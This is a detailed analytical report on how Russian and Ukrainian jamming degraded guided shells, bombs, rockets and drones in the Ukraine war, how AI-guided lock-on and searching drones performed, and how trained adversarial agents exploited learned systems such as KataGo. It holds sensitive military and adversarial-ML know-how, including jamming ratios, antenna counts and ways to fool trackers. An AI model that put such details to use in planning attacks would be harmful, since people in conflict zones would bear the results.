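Jamming was probably not the only cause. Ukraine saw guided 155 mm shells from other countries decline similarly, including some that do not use satellite guidance, and nobody has explained why. Jamming satellite signals cannot have misled shells that don't use them, but it could have affected those shells indirectly. Ukrainian gunners often get a target's position from a drone, and a drone with a jammed receiver may report the wrong place. Kyiv Post adds that a drone crew may not know the target's height above sea level, which matters almost as much as its position on the map. It also reports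 that gunners found Excalibur's preparations slow and may have skipped steps.

The Economist reported that the shells had begun to fail in March 2023, with weeks passing between successful hits, and thought the jammers were more likely to be disrupting the radar fuze than the satellite receiver. That would place the loss at the fuze stage described in the first section, rather than the sensor stage. But Excalibur can also explode on impact, so crews could have avoided a fuze problem by changing a setting, and lost guidance more easily explains a decline that lasted until August. The article also quotes a Western official who said that Excalibur was hitting its targets again, but it appeared in July 2023, the month in which the Ukrainian researchers found a hit rate of 7%.

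Ukraine's military command shared these assessments with Washington in the hope of getting upgrades and direct access to manufacturers, and the officials who spoke to The Washington Post wanted to draw attention to the army's needs. Both therefore had a motive to stress jamming, which a manufacturer might fix, over mistakes by their own gunners. The American response gives their account some support, since according to the Ukrainian officials Washington stopped supplying the shells because so many failed.

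### Where "70% to 6%" came from

A more dramatic version of the Excalibur story is better known in Washington. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), written testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, put the shell's hit rate at 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later. AFCEA's *The Need for Speed With Software Delivery* reports that two months after the testimony, a senior US Army official repeated the six-week figure to reporters and credited the Hudson Institute, where Patt works.

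Patt's footnote gives his source as Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at RUSI. Watling and Sylvia (2025) later published the figures in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, which doesn't limit the decline to six weeks. Excalibur hit 70% of the time when it was first deployed, with wrong coordinates causing most of the misses, and 6% of the time by August 2023. The shell was in Ukraine by September 2022, so the decline took most of a year. Patt seems to have told the hearing that it happened over "a few months", according to a news report copied into the pilots' forum thread *Ukraine War Thread Part 2*.

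The six-week figure may have originally described the sharpest part of the drop, in the spring of 2023. Both versions end at 6% in the same month, so they probably rest on the same Ukrainian data and do not confirm each other. The higher starting point could also be right, because the Ukrainian study began only in December 2022, when Russian units had already had some months to react.

Either version fits the pattern of decay, but the timing counts against the rule of thumb in Patt's testimony that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Excalibur was still hitting 55% of the time at least four months after it arrived.

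Excalibur's loss of effectiveness was unusual because the countermeasure already existed when the weapon arrived. Russia had used its jamming vehicles in Ukraine in 2014 and in Syria from 2015. An American official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some guided weapons. Trials against a copy of the Zhitel could therefore have revealed Excalibur's weakness, which would have been impossible if the jammer had been new. But trials could not have predicted when Russia would have enough jammers in the right places, which is what changed in 2023.

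### The winged bomb

The JDAM-ER is a JDAM kit with wings, which let an ordinary bomb glide more than 70 km. It reached Ukraine in February 2023 and surprised the Russians. Within weeks its hit rate had dropped, and bombs were landing between 20 metres and 1.2 km from their targets, according to the assessments seen by The Washington Post. The leaked Pentagon documents of that spring indicate that jamming may have caused four of nine strikes to miss. Nine strikes are too few to establish the general rate. If each strike had the same chance of missing, that chance could plausibly have been anything from one in seven to four in five.

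A JDAM that only loses the satellite signal should fall back on its inertial sensors and land within tens of metres. A miss of a kilometre suggests that the bomb had accepted a false position or had never had a good one. Ukraine was dropping the bombs from Soviet-built MiG-29 and Su-27 fighters, which engineers had adapted with special pylons and a tablet computer in the cockpit. Before release, an American aircraft sends the bomb its own position and speed, along with what the receiver needs to use the encrypted signal. Kyiv Post doubted whether the Soviet jets could do all of this.

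An error at the start of a long glide has more time to grow. At an assumed 250 metres a second, a 70 km flight lasts 280 seconds, almost three times the period for which the US Air Force quotes its 30-metre figure. If the 30 metres came from a small error in the bomb's starting speed, the error would grow to 84 metres by the end of the flight. If it came from a constant fault in the sensors that measure acceleration, it would grow with the square of the time, to about 235 metres.

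The American fix fits this explanation. According to the leaked documents, engineers made sure that each bomb had a good satellite signal before it left the aircraft. Improved guidance systems followed in May 2023. Russia then added more jamming over the summer, and hit rates fell to their lowest point in July. Over much of the year, though, more than 60% of the bombs hit. The JDAM-ER remained useful through jamming, American fixes and more jamming in about five months, so it is a better guide than Excalibur to what happens when the supplier keeps working on a weapon.

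In the spring of 2024 the US Air Force ordered $23.6 million worth of seekers that let the JDAM-ER bomb home in on GPS jammers, according to TWZ's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers*. Technology from the seekers' maker had flown on small American bombs in a test in December 2020. Like the Serbian radar crews in 1999, a jammer's crew must then switch off or risk being hit. A count of destroyed jammers would therefore understate the seekers' effect, because it would leave out those that crews switched off. Neither the Pentagon nor Ukraine has said publicly how the seekers performed in combat.

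The best indirect evidence on the JDAM-ER is that Ukraine still wants it. *Ukraine conflict* (Jennings, 2026) reports that on 5 May 2026 the US State Department approved the sale of 1,532 more tail kits and related equipment for an estimated $373.6 million. This shows that the bomb is worth having, but the jamming problem may remain unsolved, since an army short of weapons may buy one that works only some of the time.

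### One bomb, two launchers

The GBU-39, or small diameter bomb, worked well in Ukraine when dropped from aircraft but poorly when launched from the ground. Ukraine began dropping it from aircraft in November 2023, and nearly 90% of the bombs hit their targets, according to the assessments. Boeing and Saab had also mounted the bomb on an old artillery rocket so that ground troops could fire it about 150 km. This version, the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB), has the same guidance system as the air-dropped one. Saab had claimed that it would land within three feet of its target and resist jamming, according to TWZ's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine For Its Second Try*. Ukrainian troops found it ineffective and stopped using it.

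Jamming alone should have affected the two versions more equally. The ground-launched bomb flies nearly twice as far, which gives its inertial sensors more time to drift once the signal is gone. It must also survive the acceleration of a rocket launch. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said in April 2024 that a weapon adapted for launch from the ground had failed for several reasons, including jamming and problems with tactics and supply. He did not name the weapon, but experts took him to mean the GLSDB. He said soldiers under fire will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". A weapon that hits half the time will miss three times in a row one time in eight, so soldiers may abandon some useful weapons.

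The repair suggests that hardware was part of the problem. Petriv's *US Restarts GLSDB Shipments to Ukraine After Upgrades to Counter Russian Jamming* cites a Reuters report of 13 March 2025 that engineers had strengthened connections inside the GLSDB and test-fired 19 of the weapons in the preceding weeks, and that a stockpile was waiting in Europe. The report did not say how many of the 19 hit their targets, and it is unclear how closely the tests reproduced Russian jamming. If loose connections were failing under the stress of launch, the GLSDB's first use failed in the way the Sparrow's did, with jamming as an additional problem.

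The air-dropped bomb's high score is also harder to interpret than it seems. The Ukrainian assessors attributed it to the bomb's small size, which makes it harder for the Russians to detect and shoot down. That would help more bombs arrive, but it would not obviously affect whether their receivers can pick up satellite signals.

### HIMARS rockets

HIMARS is a truck-mounted launcher whose satellite-guided rockets, called GMLRS, destroyed Russian ammunition depots and command posts in 2022. Ukrainian officials have given conflicting accounts of how jamming affected the rockets. One told The Washington Post that they became "completely ineffective" in the second year of the war. Another said that Kyiv still considered them effective, though jamming could push them 50 feet or more off target. The Ukrainian assessments did not cover these rockets, so there is no hit rate to show which account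 is more accurate.

The two statements may describe different targets. A depot is large and full of explosives, so a rocket that lands 15 metres from the aiming point will often still destroy it. The second official's example was a pontoon bridge, where a ten-metre error puts the rocket in the river. Kyiv Post pointed out that such a bridge is only about three metres wide, so most long-range weapons would struggle to hit it even without jamming. By 2023 the Russians had also moved many depots out of the rockets' range, leaving smaller and less valuable targets.

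Ukraine has adapted by attacking known jammers with drones before firing its rockets, which has worked in some cases. Withington told The New York Times that destroying fixed radars and jammers in Crimea opened the way for strikes on headquarters and depots. In January 2024, Ukrainian commanders also asked for old M26 rockets, which are unguided, so jammers can't affect them. They don't need to land precisely because they scatter small bombs over a wide area.

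Jamming creates problems for Russia, which help explain why the jamming's effects come and go. A powerful transmitter is easy to find, and Russia has had to move many of its best ones away from the front. The jammers also interfere with Russian radios and satellite receivers. By the summer of 2023 the Americans were sending maps of the jamming to Ukraine 32 times a day so that Ukrainian drone crews could find the gaps.

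The problem persisted in late 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, a summary of RUSI research, reports that jamming still plays a significant part in defending against GMLRS rockets near the front, and that Ukrainian units still have trouble getting accurate coordinates. It adds that hit rates can recover when units combine good reconnaissance, jamming and the right mix of weapons.

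Weapons that do not depend on a single signal have held up better against jamming. The British Storm Shadow cruise missile supplements satellite navigation by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map, and some drones now navigate by camera alone. But missiles that resist jamming can still be shot down. The Ukrainian officers cited by Militarnyi say Russian air defences can often shoot down more than half of the Storm Shadows and other expensive missiles in an attack.

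### Russian glide bombs and the antenna race

Russia has had the same trouble with its weapons. Early in 2024 its aircraft were dropping about 100 winged, satellite-guided bombs a day, which helped its infantry take the town of Avdiivka. A year later, the Russian military blog Fighterbomber complained that Ukrainian jammers covered every important target and that hitting one could take 16 bombs. The complaint reached Western readers through Forbes and *Russia's Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise*, an article from UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government.

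If 16 bombs give a 90% chance of at least one hit, each bomb has about a 13% chance of hitting, assuming they succeed or fail independently. That assumption is doubtful, since all 16 would fly through the same jamming. The 16-bomb estimate comes from a blogger who wanted the Russian air force to get better equipment, although he had no reason to flatter Ukraine. The Ukrainian military's own record of JDAM misses contradicts UNITED24 Media's claim that Western bombs, unlike the Russian ones, stay accurate under heavy jamming because of their inertial backup.

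Jamming made both sides' weapons less accurate within about two years, so it is hard to blame one country's engineering or one army's gunners. The Russian bombs, too, seem to have lost accuracy over time, since they had worked for about a year before the jamming became dense enough to disrupt them.

Russia has responded with better antennas. Ukrainian specialists who take apart the wreckage of Russian drones and glide bombs have reported receivers with four elements, then eight, and later twelve or sixteen. By the rule given earlier, an antenna with four elements can cancel three jammers and one with sixteen can cancel fifteen. Ukraine's simplest answer is to place more jammers around a target, but each must have a clear line to the bomb and be in a noticeably different direction from the others, and the Russians can find and attack each one. The bomb also loses any satellites near the direction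 of a jammer it cancels. Adding antenna elements changes one component, while adding jammers takes more vehicles, crews and power at every place worth defending, so each improvement in the antennas demands more from the defender than the last.

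## Battlefield reports and field trials: drones that guide themselves or pick targets

Better antennas protect a weapon that steers by satellite, but most small attack drones in Ukraine also need a radio link to a pilot, which jammers can also cut. Both armies have responded by fitting drones with a camera and a computer that can finish the attack alone. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons under the American definition, but they offer the closest thing to direct evidence of how autonomous weapons perform against a real enemy.

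### Radio-steered, lock-on and searching drones

The pilot of a radio-steered drone watches video from its camera and steers it all the way to the target. The pilot of a lock-on drone finds and picks the target, then hands over to an onboard computer that flies the last stretch even if the link to the pilot fails. A searching drone flies to an area, looks for targets and chooses one itself, so it is the only one of the three that counts as an autonomous weapon.

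Ukrainians often call all of these drones "autonomous" or "AI", as both *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, and *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, note. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that real autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", so most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns lock-on drones.

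### Why jamming pushed guidance on board

In 2022 Russia's jammers rode on trucks. By the end of 2023, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, both sides had jammers weighing between 1 and 30 kg, small enough for a single vehicle or soldier. A small jammer on the target can overpower a distant pilot because it is so much closer to the drone:

jamming ÷ control signal, at the drone = (jammer power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

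Suppose the pilot is 10 km away and the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful. When the drone is 1 km from the jammer, the jamming is 100 times as strong as the pilot's signal, and at 100 metres it is 10,000 times as strong. If the drone's receiver can tolerate jamming up to 100 times as strong as the signal (an invented figure), the pilot loses control for the last kilometre. Flying low makes this worse because hills and buildings come between the drone and its pilot.

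The pilot of a lock-on drone must therefore choose a target before jamming cuts the link. CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. In the example, a drone that locks on at 300 metres loses its pilot 700 metres before it can lock on, while one that locks on at 1 km does so just in time. But a jammer with four times the power would cut the link at 2 km, too early for a drone that locks on at 1 km.

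Engineers also found a simpler way than autonomy to get around jamming, which is to have the drone trail a thin optical cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Jammers can't disrupt signals in the cable. Ukraine began experimenting with these drones in 2022, and Russia began producing them in large numbers in November 2024. They usually fly 10 to 25 km. The cable makes them heavier, slower and harder to control, but a person can steer them until impact. Both sides still use cables as well as autonomy.

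### How the camera follows a target

The onboard guidance is usually a small computer and a camera mounted alongside the drone's normal controls. The pilot places a box around the target on the screen. In a simple system, the computer stores the part of the image inside the box, then searches each new frame for the part that matches it best. It uses that part's distance from the centre of the frame to work out how far the drone should turn. The target looks larger as the drone approaches, so the computer keeps replacing the stored image with a newer one. If each replacement includes a little more background, the box can slide off the target and on to a bush beside it.

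Such a system tracks contrast and does not use machine learning. More advanced ones use software trained on battlefield images to tell a tank from a truck, which helps the drone find its target again after something blocks its view. Kostiuk and colleagues add that engineers tune each system to a particular airframe, and that crews choose between day and night cameras before a mission and cannot swap the guidance units in the field.

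The drone has to keep correcting its course because targets move. Forces News reports that the final phase covers about 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover that distance. In that time, a truck driving at 50 km/h moves 250 metres.

### Success rates with and without onboard guidance

In the most quoted comparison, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful engagements from 10–20% to 70–80% and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent, since a drone that succeeds 12% of the time needs about eight attempts on average for one success, and one that succeeds 75% of the time needs 1.3. But they probably come from the same interviews, so the drone counts don't confirm the success rates.

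CSIS notes that the guided drones are not very precise and that Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a success does not necessarily mean a destroyed target. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. Another seller, the American drone maker Anduril, gave a similar baseline, saying that intense jamming early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15% (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*).

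A more serious weakness of the comparison is that AI-enhanced drones were rare. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. The units that received them may have had better pilots or more help from the manufacturers, and Russian troops had little reason to adapt to such a rare weapon. The 70–80% figure may therefore overstate the drones' effectiveness as much as the Sidewinder's results over the Taiwan Strait overstated the missile's.

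Later sources also report that aiming software helps, but they give fewer figures. Kostiuk and colleagues write that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in positions, but they give no percentage. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites a Ukrainian pilot who told Reuters that without such help he could not have hit what looked like a tank about 20 km away. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones, and describes the jamming problem as largely solved.

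In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry said that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold that year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The figure doesn't show how many strikes succeeded, but it does show that units want the drones and that Russia now has a strong reason to counter them. The ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, had also run trials in which each drone had to fly 2 km, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. Such a vehicle is a harder target than the straight-flying ones of the 1960s. But the vehicle's crew in these trials does not shoot back or hide, and a 2 km flight gives jammers and gunners little time.

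Onboard guidance also cannot help a drone that never arrives. Militarnyi, summarising research by RUSI, reports that about 10% of Ukraine's attacking long-range drones reach their targets. The figure measures arrivals, not damage. If three in four of the drones that arrive hit what they aimed at, 7.5% of all drones launched would succeed, and better cameras could raise that to 10% at most.

### Western drones that struggled at the front

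Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war. Ghost does reconnaissance, so its record is evidence about jamming, not about hitting targets. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites four people familiar with the matter who said that the first model could not withstand Russian electronic warfare. One of them said that the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could throw a flight off course. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that a redesigned model, Ghost X, had fixed the problems when it reached the front in December 2023. The company also says that Ghost X met new performance standards in the US government's electronic warfare tests.

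Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can carry explosives, did badly too. About 100 went to Ukraine in 2023. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they often lost contact and could not hit their targets, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril has acknowledged that both drones struggled early on, which is the strongest evidence in the case because the admission goes against the company's interests. The company also says that Altius has destroyed many valuable Russian targets. Britain announced in March 2025 that an international fund would buy more of them for Ukraine, and its defence ministry later said that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied.

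Some of the failures had nothing to do with Russia. In November 2025 one Altius fell 8,000 feet to the ground during a US Air Force test in Florida, and another spiralled down in a separate test. Anduril called these "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and its chief executive told Semafor that the bad publicity was what happens "when you disrupt an industry". Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed, so the two crashes do not give a failure rate.

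The German company Helsing first supplied Ukraine with a simpler drone, the HF-1, and then with the HX-2, which weighs 12 kg, has an advertised range of up to 100 km, and uses onboard software to lock on to targets. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing a leaked presentation and unnamed sources, that Ukraine was holding off on new orders (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, 2026). According to Espreso, five people in Germany and Ukraine said that jamming near the front cut Helsing's drones off from their operators. Only 25% of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests, which three sources blamed on the catapult.

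When the HX-2 did fly, it hit its target in five of 14 cases (36%), according to a second leak, a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's summary of reporting by the German newspaper *WELT*. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The newspaper attributed most of the misses to unstable video, weak target acquisition and a touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres, rather than to Russian air defences. Jamming could also have caused the unstable video, so enemy action may still explain some of the misses.

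The first leak's figure is a share of attempted launches, and the second's is a share of drones that flew. If both figures applied to the same drones, 9% of attempted launches would have ended in a hit (25% × 36%). But they come from different documents and may concern different batches.

Helsing rejected Bloomberg's account. According to Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, the company says the HX-2 scored at or very near 100% in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and that the Ukrainian unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. A spokeswoman for Germany's defence ministry told reporters that the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the leaked presentation, according to Kyiv Post.

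If the leaked figures are right, the drones did worse at the front than in trials, by too much for chance to explain. The cause is less clear. Bloomberg's sources also said that some delivered drones lacked features that Helsing had described as standard. If onboard guidance was among them, the poor results would be those of drones steered by radio. The catapult failures, however, resemble the Sparrow motors that failed to ignite.

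Helsing's reputation had improved by the autumn. An industry source told Janes that Ukrainian crews had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. The source praised the drone's ability to strike near Donetsk, where Russia jams the Starlink satellite service that other drones use (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). Helsing also claimed a "100% strike rate" in a European Defence Agency trial in Portugal that ended on 14 October, with satellite navigation jammed throughout the attack and some of the targets moving. If the trial had ten shots, for example, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true rate of 74%. Helsing described jamming of satellite signals, whereas Bloomberg's sources had complained about the link to the operator.

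The Ukrainian website Defense Express warned that outsiders could hardly verify the new claims, according to Channel 24's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*. The HX-2's reported mission success rate of up to 70% is even less well supported. *ВСУ подтвердили использование немецких барражирующих боеприпасов HX-2*, on the Russian news aggregator VPK.name, attributes the figure to The New York Times.

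| Drone | Rate | What counted as success | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-steered drones, to early 2025 | 10–20% | Successful engagement | Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, to CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation, to early 2025 | 70–80% | Strike within a "reasonable radius" | The same |
| Long-range strike drones | about 10% | Reaching the target | RUSI |
| HX-2, front-line tests | 25% | Leaving the launcher | Bloomberg's sources |
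| HX-2, in combat | 36% (5 of 14) | Hitting the target | Ukrainian document, via Welt |
| HX-2, trials in three countries | near 100% | Hitting the target | Helsing |

Some Western drones disappointed, but Ukrainian crews kept using the American-developed Hornet in large numbers, as they did not with Excalibur. Hornet flies 30 to 200 km, costs thousands of dollars, and homes in on targets with onboard software, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. Analysts assessed 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles by drones of this class in May 2026, and Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets that summer, according to Channel 24. These figures can't be combined into a hit rate, because analysts can only count strikes they have evidence of, the 130 covers one type of target, and the launches came after May.

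### Drones that choose

According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the Ukrainian Saker Scout can identify up to 64 types of military target and send back their coordinates. This automates the search, but the drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person then decides whether to strike. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes the next step, in which an operator guides the drone to an area, the link fails, and the drone looks for and identifies a target on its own. He doubted that operators would disappear soon, because an error on a 200 km flight could endanger the drone's own side or civilians.

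Russia may have moved closer to drones that pick their own targets. Its Tyuvik drone, which went into series production in May 2025, attacks on its own only after an operator has picked the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The newer jet-powered Geran-4 can recognise and lock on to targets in its last seconds of flight, a Ukrainian air force officer warned in VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran*. In late September 2026 a single jet-powered Geran hit a locomotive in the Odesa region. An investigator cannot tell from the wreckage whether an operator chose the locomotive, a planner loaded its position, or the software picked it out. Turning a lock-on drone into an autonomous weapon may take only a few lines of code and an order, so armies could do it without outsiders noticing.

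Software for flying groups of drones is at an earlier stage. The Ukrainian company Swarmer trained its software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions to imitate experienced pilots, and units typically use it to fly three to eight drones at once. Soldiers remain cautious about it because of unreliable communications and higher costs. The training data also reflects how Russian forces behaved in those missions, so a change in their behavior would create a distribution shift. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

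### Countermeasures against onboard guidance

Nets, guns and interceptor drones physically stop a drone, so they can work whether a person or software is steering it. Kostiuk and colleagues describe defenders on both sides moving from jamming towards physical protection as drones became harder to jam. Soldiers added improvised armour to vehicles and shot at drones with small arms, and later sent up interceptor drones. Ukraine has also placed more than a dozen automated gun turrets near Kyiv. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), an air force reserve officer explains that the turrets use their own cameras and software to put a cloud of fragments in the path of a jet drone on its final approach. He does not say how often they succeed.

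Decoys, camouflage and smoke are meant to fool or block a drone's camera, and how well they work depends on whether the pilot or the drone picks the target. A drone that searches for its own targets has no pilot to recognise a decoy. The pilot of a lock-on drone may also miss one, because a dummy tank is visible only through shaky video from a kilometre away. Smoke is most useful after the pilot hands control to the tracker and can no longer fly around it, although this conclusion rests on how the tracker works, not on battlefield counts.

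CSIS reports that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But it also reports that the software has trouble with camouflaged or fast-moving targets, and that developers must keep feeding it new battlefield data as the enemy refines its evasion. These findings may all be true if the software recognizes decoys it was trained on but is fooled by new ones, much as the AIM-9P rejected American flares but followed Soviet ones. Controlled experiments on fooling learned systems can test this more directly than interviews with manufacturers.

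Speed was an effective countermeasure for a while. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, whose title points to a 2027 deadline and so a date around mid-2025, reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. By 2026 the Ukrainian trials required drones to hit a moving vehicle, and Hornet and similar drones were striking trucks on Russian supply roads. Poor visibility is a harder problem. VietNamNet notes that fog, or darkness without a good infrared camera, can make machine vision less effective.

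### How long a new drone keeps its advantage

Estimates of how long the enemy takes to respond to a new drone range from two weeks to more than a year, partly because people measure different things.

| Change | Reply | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones, spring 2022 | Russian truck jammers, then Ukrainian amplifiers and better antennas by autumn | about 6 months for both | Dates in Kostiuk and colleagues |
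| Radio-steered attack drones, early 2023 | Portable jammers, during 2023 | under a year | Dates in Kostiuk and colleagues |
| Jamming of Ghost, 2022–23 | Ghost X, December 2023 | under 2 years | Reuters, Anduril |
| New drone hardware | Enemy copy | weeks | Opinion, in CSIS |
| New reconnaissance drone, mid-2022 | Need for a redesign | 6 months | Maker's forecast |
| Any new weapon | First countermeasures | about 2 weeks | Opinion, in Patt's testimony |

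Only the first three rows are based on dated events, and those dates are approximate. The forecast came from KrattWorks, an Estonian drone company, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Kostiuk and colleagues also warn that lessons about drones and jamming can go out of date "within weeks". The short estimates mostly cover a change of frequency or a copied part, while the longer ones cover an army getting enough new equipment to the front to affect the average flight.

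Onboard guidance can't be added to this table yet because the enemy's response has no identifiable start date. Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024 and used them on a large scale from 2025, but guns and nets were already in use. The countermeasure that would matter most for autonomous weapons is one that exploits their software. Each success rate above is a single figure, so it can't show whether such a countermeasure has begun to work. Monthly hit rates for the same drone would show this, as they did for Excalibur.

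Even those would need careful reading, because the weapon changes along with the enemy. *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, published by Militarnyi, quotes a Ukrainian developer as saying that Helsing's software gets weekly updates to correct errors found in use. A hit rate taken over three months would therefore average the results of about a dozen versions. Trial results have the same problem. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* (Höller, 2026) reports that two types of German attack drone passed in November 2026, with first deliveries due before the end of the year. With weekly updates, a drone that passed in November would be running software several versions newer than the one tested by the time soldiers first fired it in combat.

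## Controlled experiments: learned systems against opponents who look for weaknesses

In an experiment, unlike in a war, researchers can freeze a piece of software and change only its opponent. Most of these experiments use games, which have clear winners and which a computer can play thousands of times.

### How to train an attacker

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play. The program starts with roughly random moves, plays against copies of itself, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that won. Its developers then measure its strength against other programs or people. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), tests against fixed opponents can reward a program that exploits those opponents' particular mistakes but is easy to exploit itself.

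Rock-paper-scissors shows how a test can miss a weakness. Suppose a program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who chooses at random it breaks even, just as a perfectly balanced program would. But an opponent who notices the habit will always play paper, winning half the games and losing a quarter. If a win counts as 1 point and a loss as −1, that opponent gains 0.25 points per game. Researchers call this gain exploitability:

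exploitability = score of the best possible reply − score of the opponent's ordinary play

In small games a computer can calculate the best reply to a program's strategy exactly. In larger games researchers instead train an attacker, a second learning program that plays repeatedly against a frozen version of the program under test, called the victim. The attacker doesn't have to be good at the game, since it only has to beat this one opponent. Its results put a lower limit on the victim's exploitability, because a better attacker may exist.

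### Simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration that an opponent can be trained to exploit a learned system's weaknesses. It used simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the games. A blocker trained for 20 million time steps to beat the runner won 86%. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

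Unfamiliar behavior alone did not defeat the runner, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker but beat the attacker in 99% of games. The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, much as a decoy does.

The method did not always work. In a sumo game, where a robot that falls over loses, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games against two of the three victims, fewer than ordinary opponents won. In a penalty shoot-out, some victims were so weak that even random or motionless opponents won 30 to 50% of the time.

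Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new attacker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the old one had, this time by tripping the runner. A runner trained only against the attacker also lost its ability to beat ordinary blockers.

These robots were far clumsier than people, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. The next experiments tested that idea on a program that played its game much better than any human.

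### KataGo

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It looks ahead before each move, and when it examines 4,096 positions per move it is already much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of KataGo. The attacker had access to KataGo's response to any position but not to the program's internals. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

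The first weakness the attacker found involved the rules. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the attacker got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

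Next they trained an attacker against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, the attacker won 96% of games against the patched program and 97% against the original. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. Examining more positions helped, but even at 10 million per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

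The attacker played Go badly, and amateurs could beat it. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's, a larger share than the simulated robots had needed. The training would take one data-centre graphics processor about 2,200 days, or a hundred of them about three weeks, which a government could easily afford.

People could copy the method without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. People had used KataGo since 2019, but nobody seems to have exploited this weakness before.

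Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it was far too weak to beat either by ordinary play. People who learned the trick did better, and have used it to beat both programs and two others. An enemy with a copy of one system could therefore find a weakness that its soldiers could use against systems it has never examined.

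### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began to repair the program in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against it, but a modified attacker with more training won 47% of its games.

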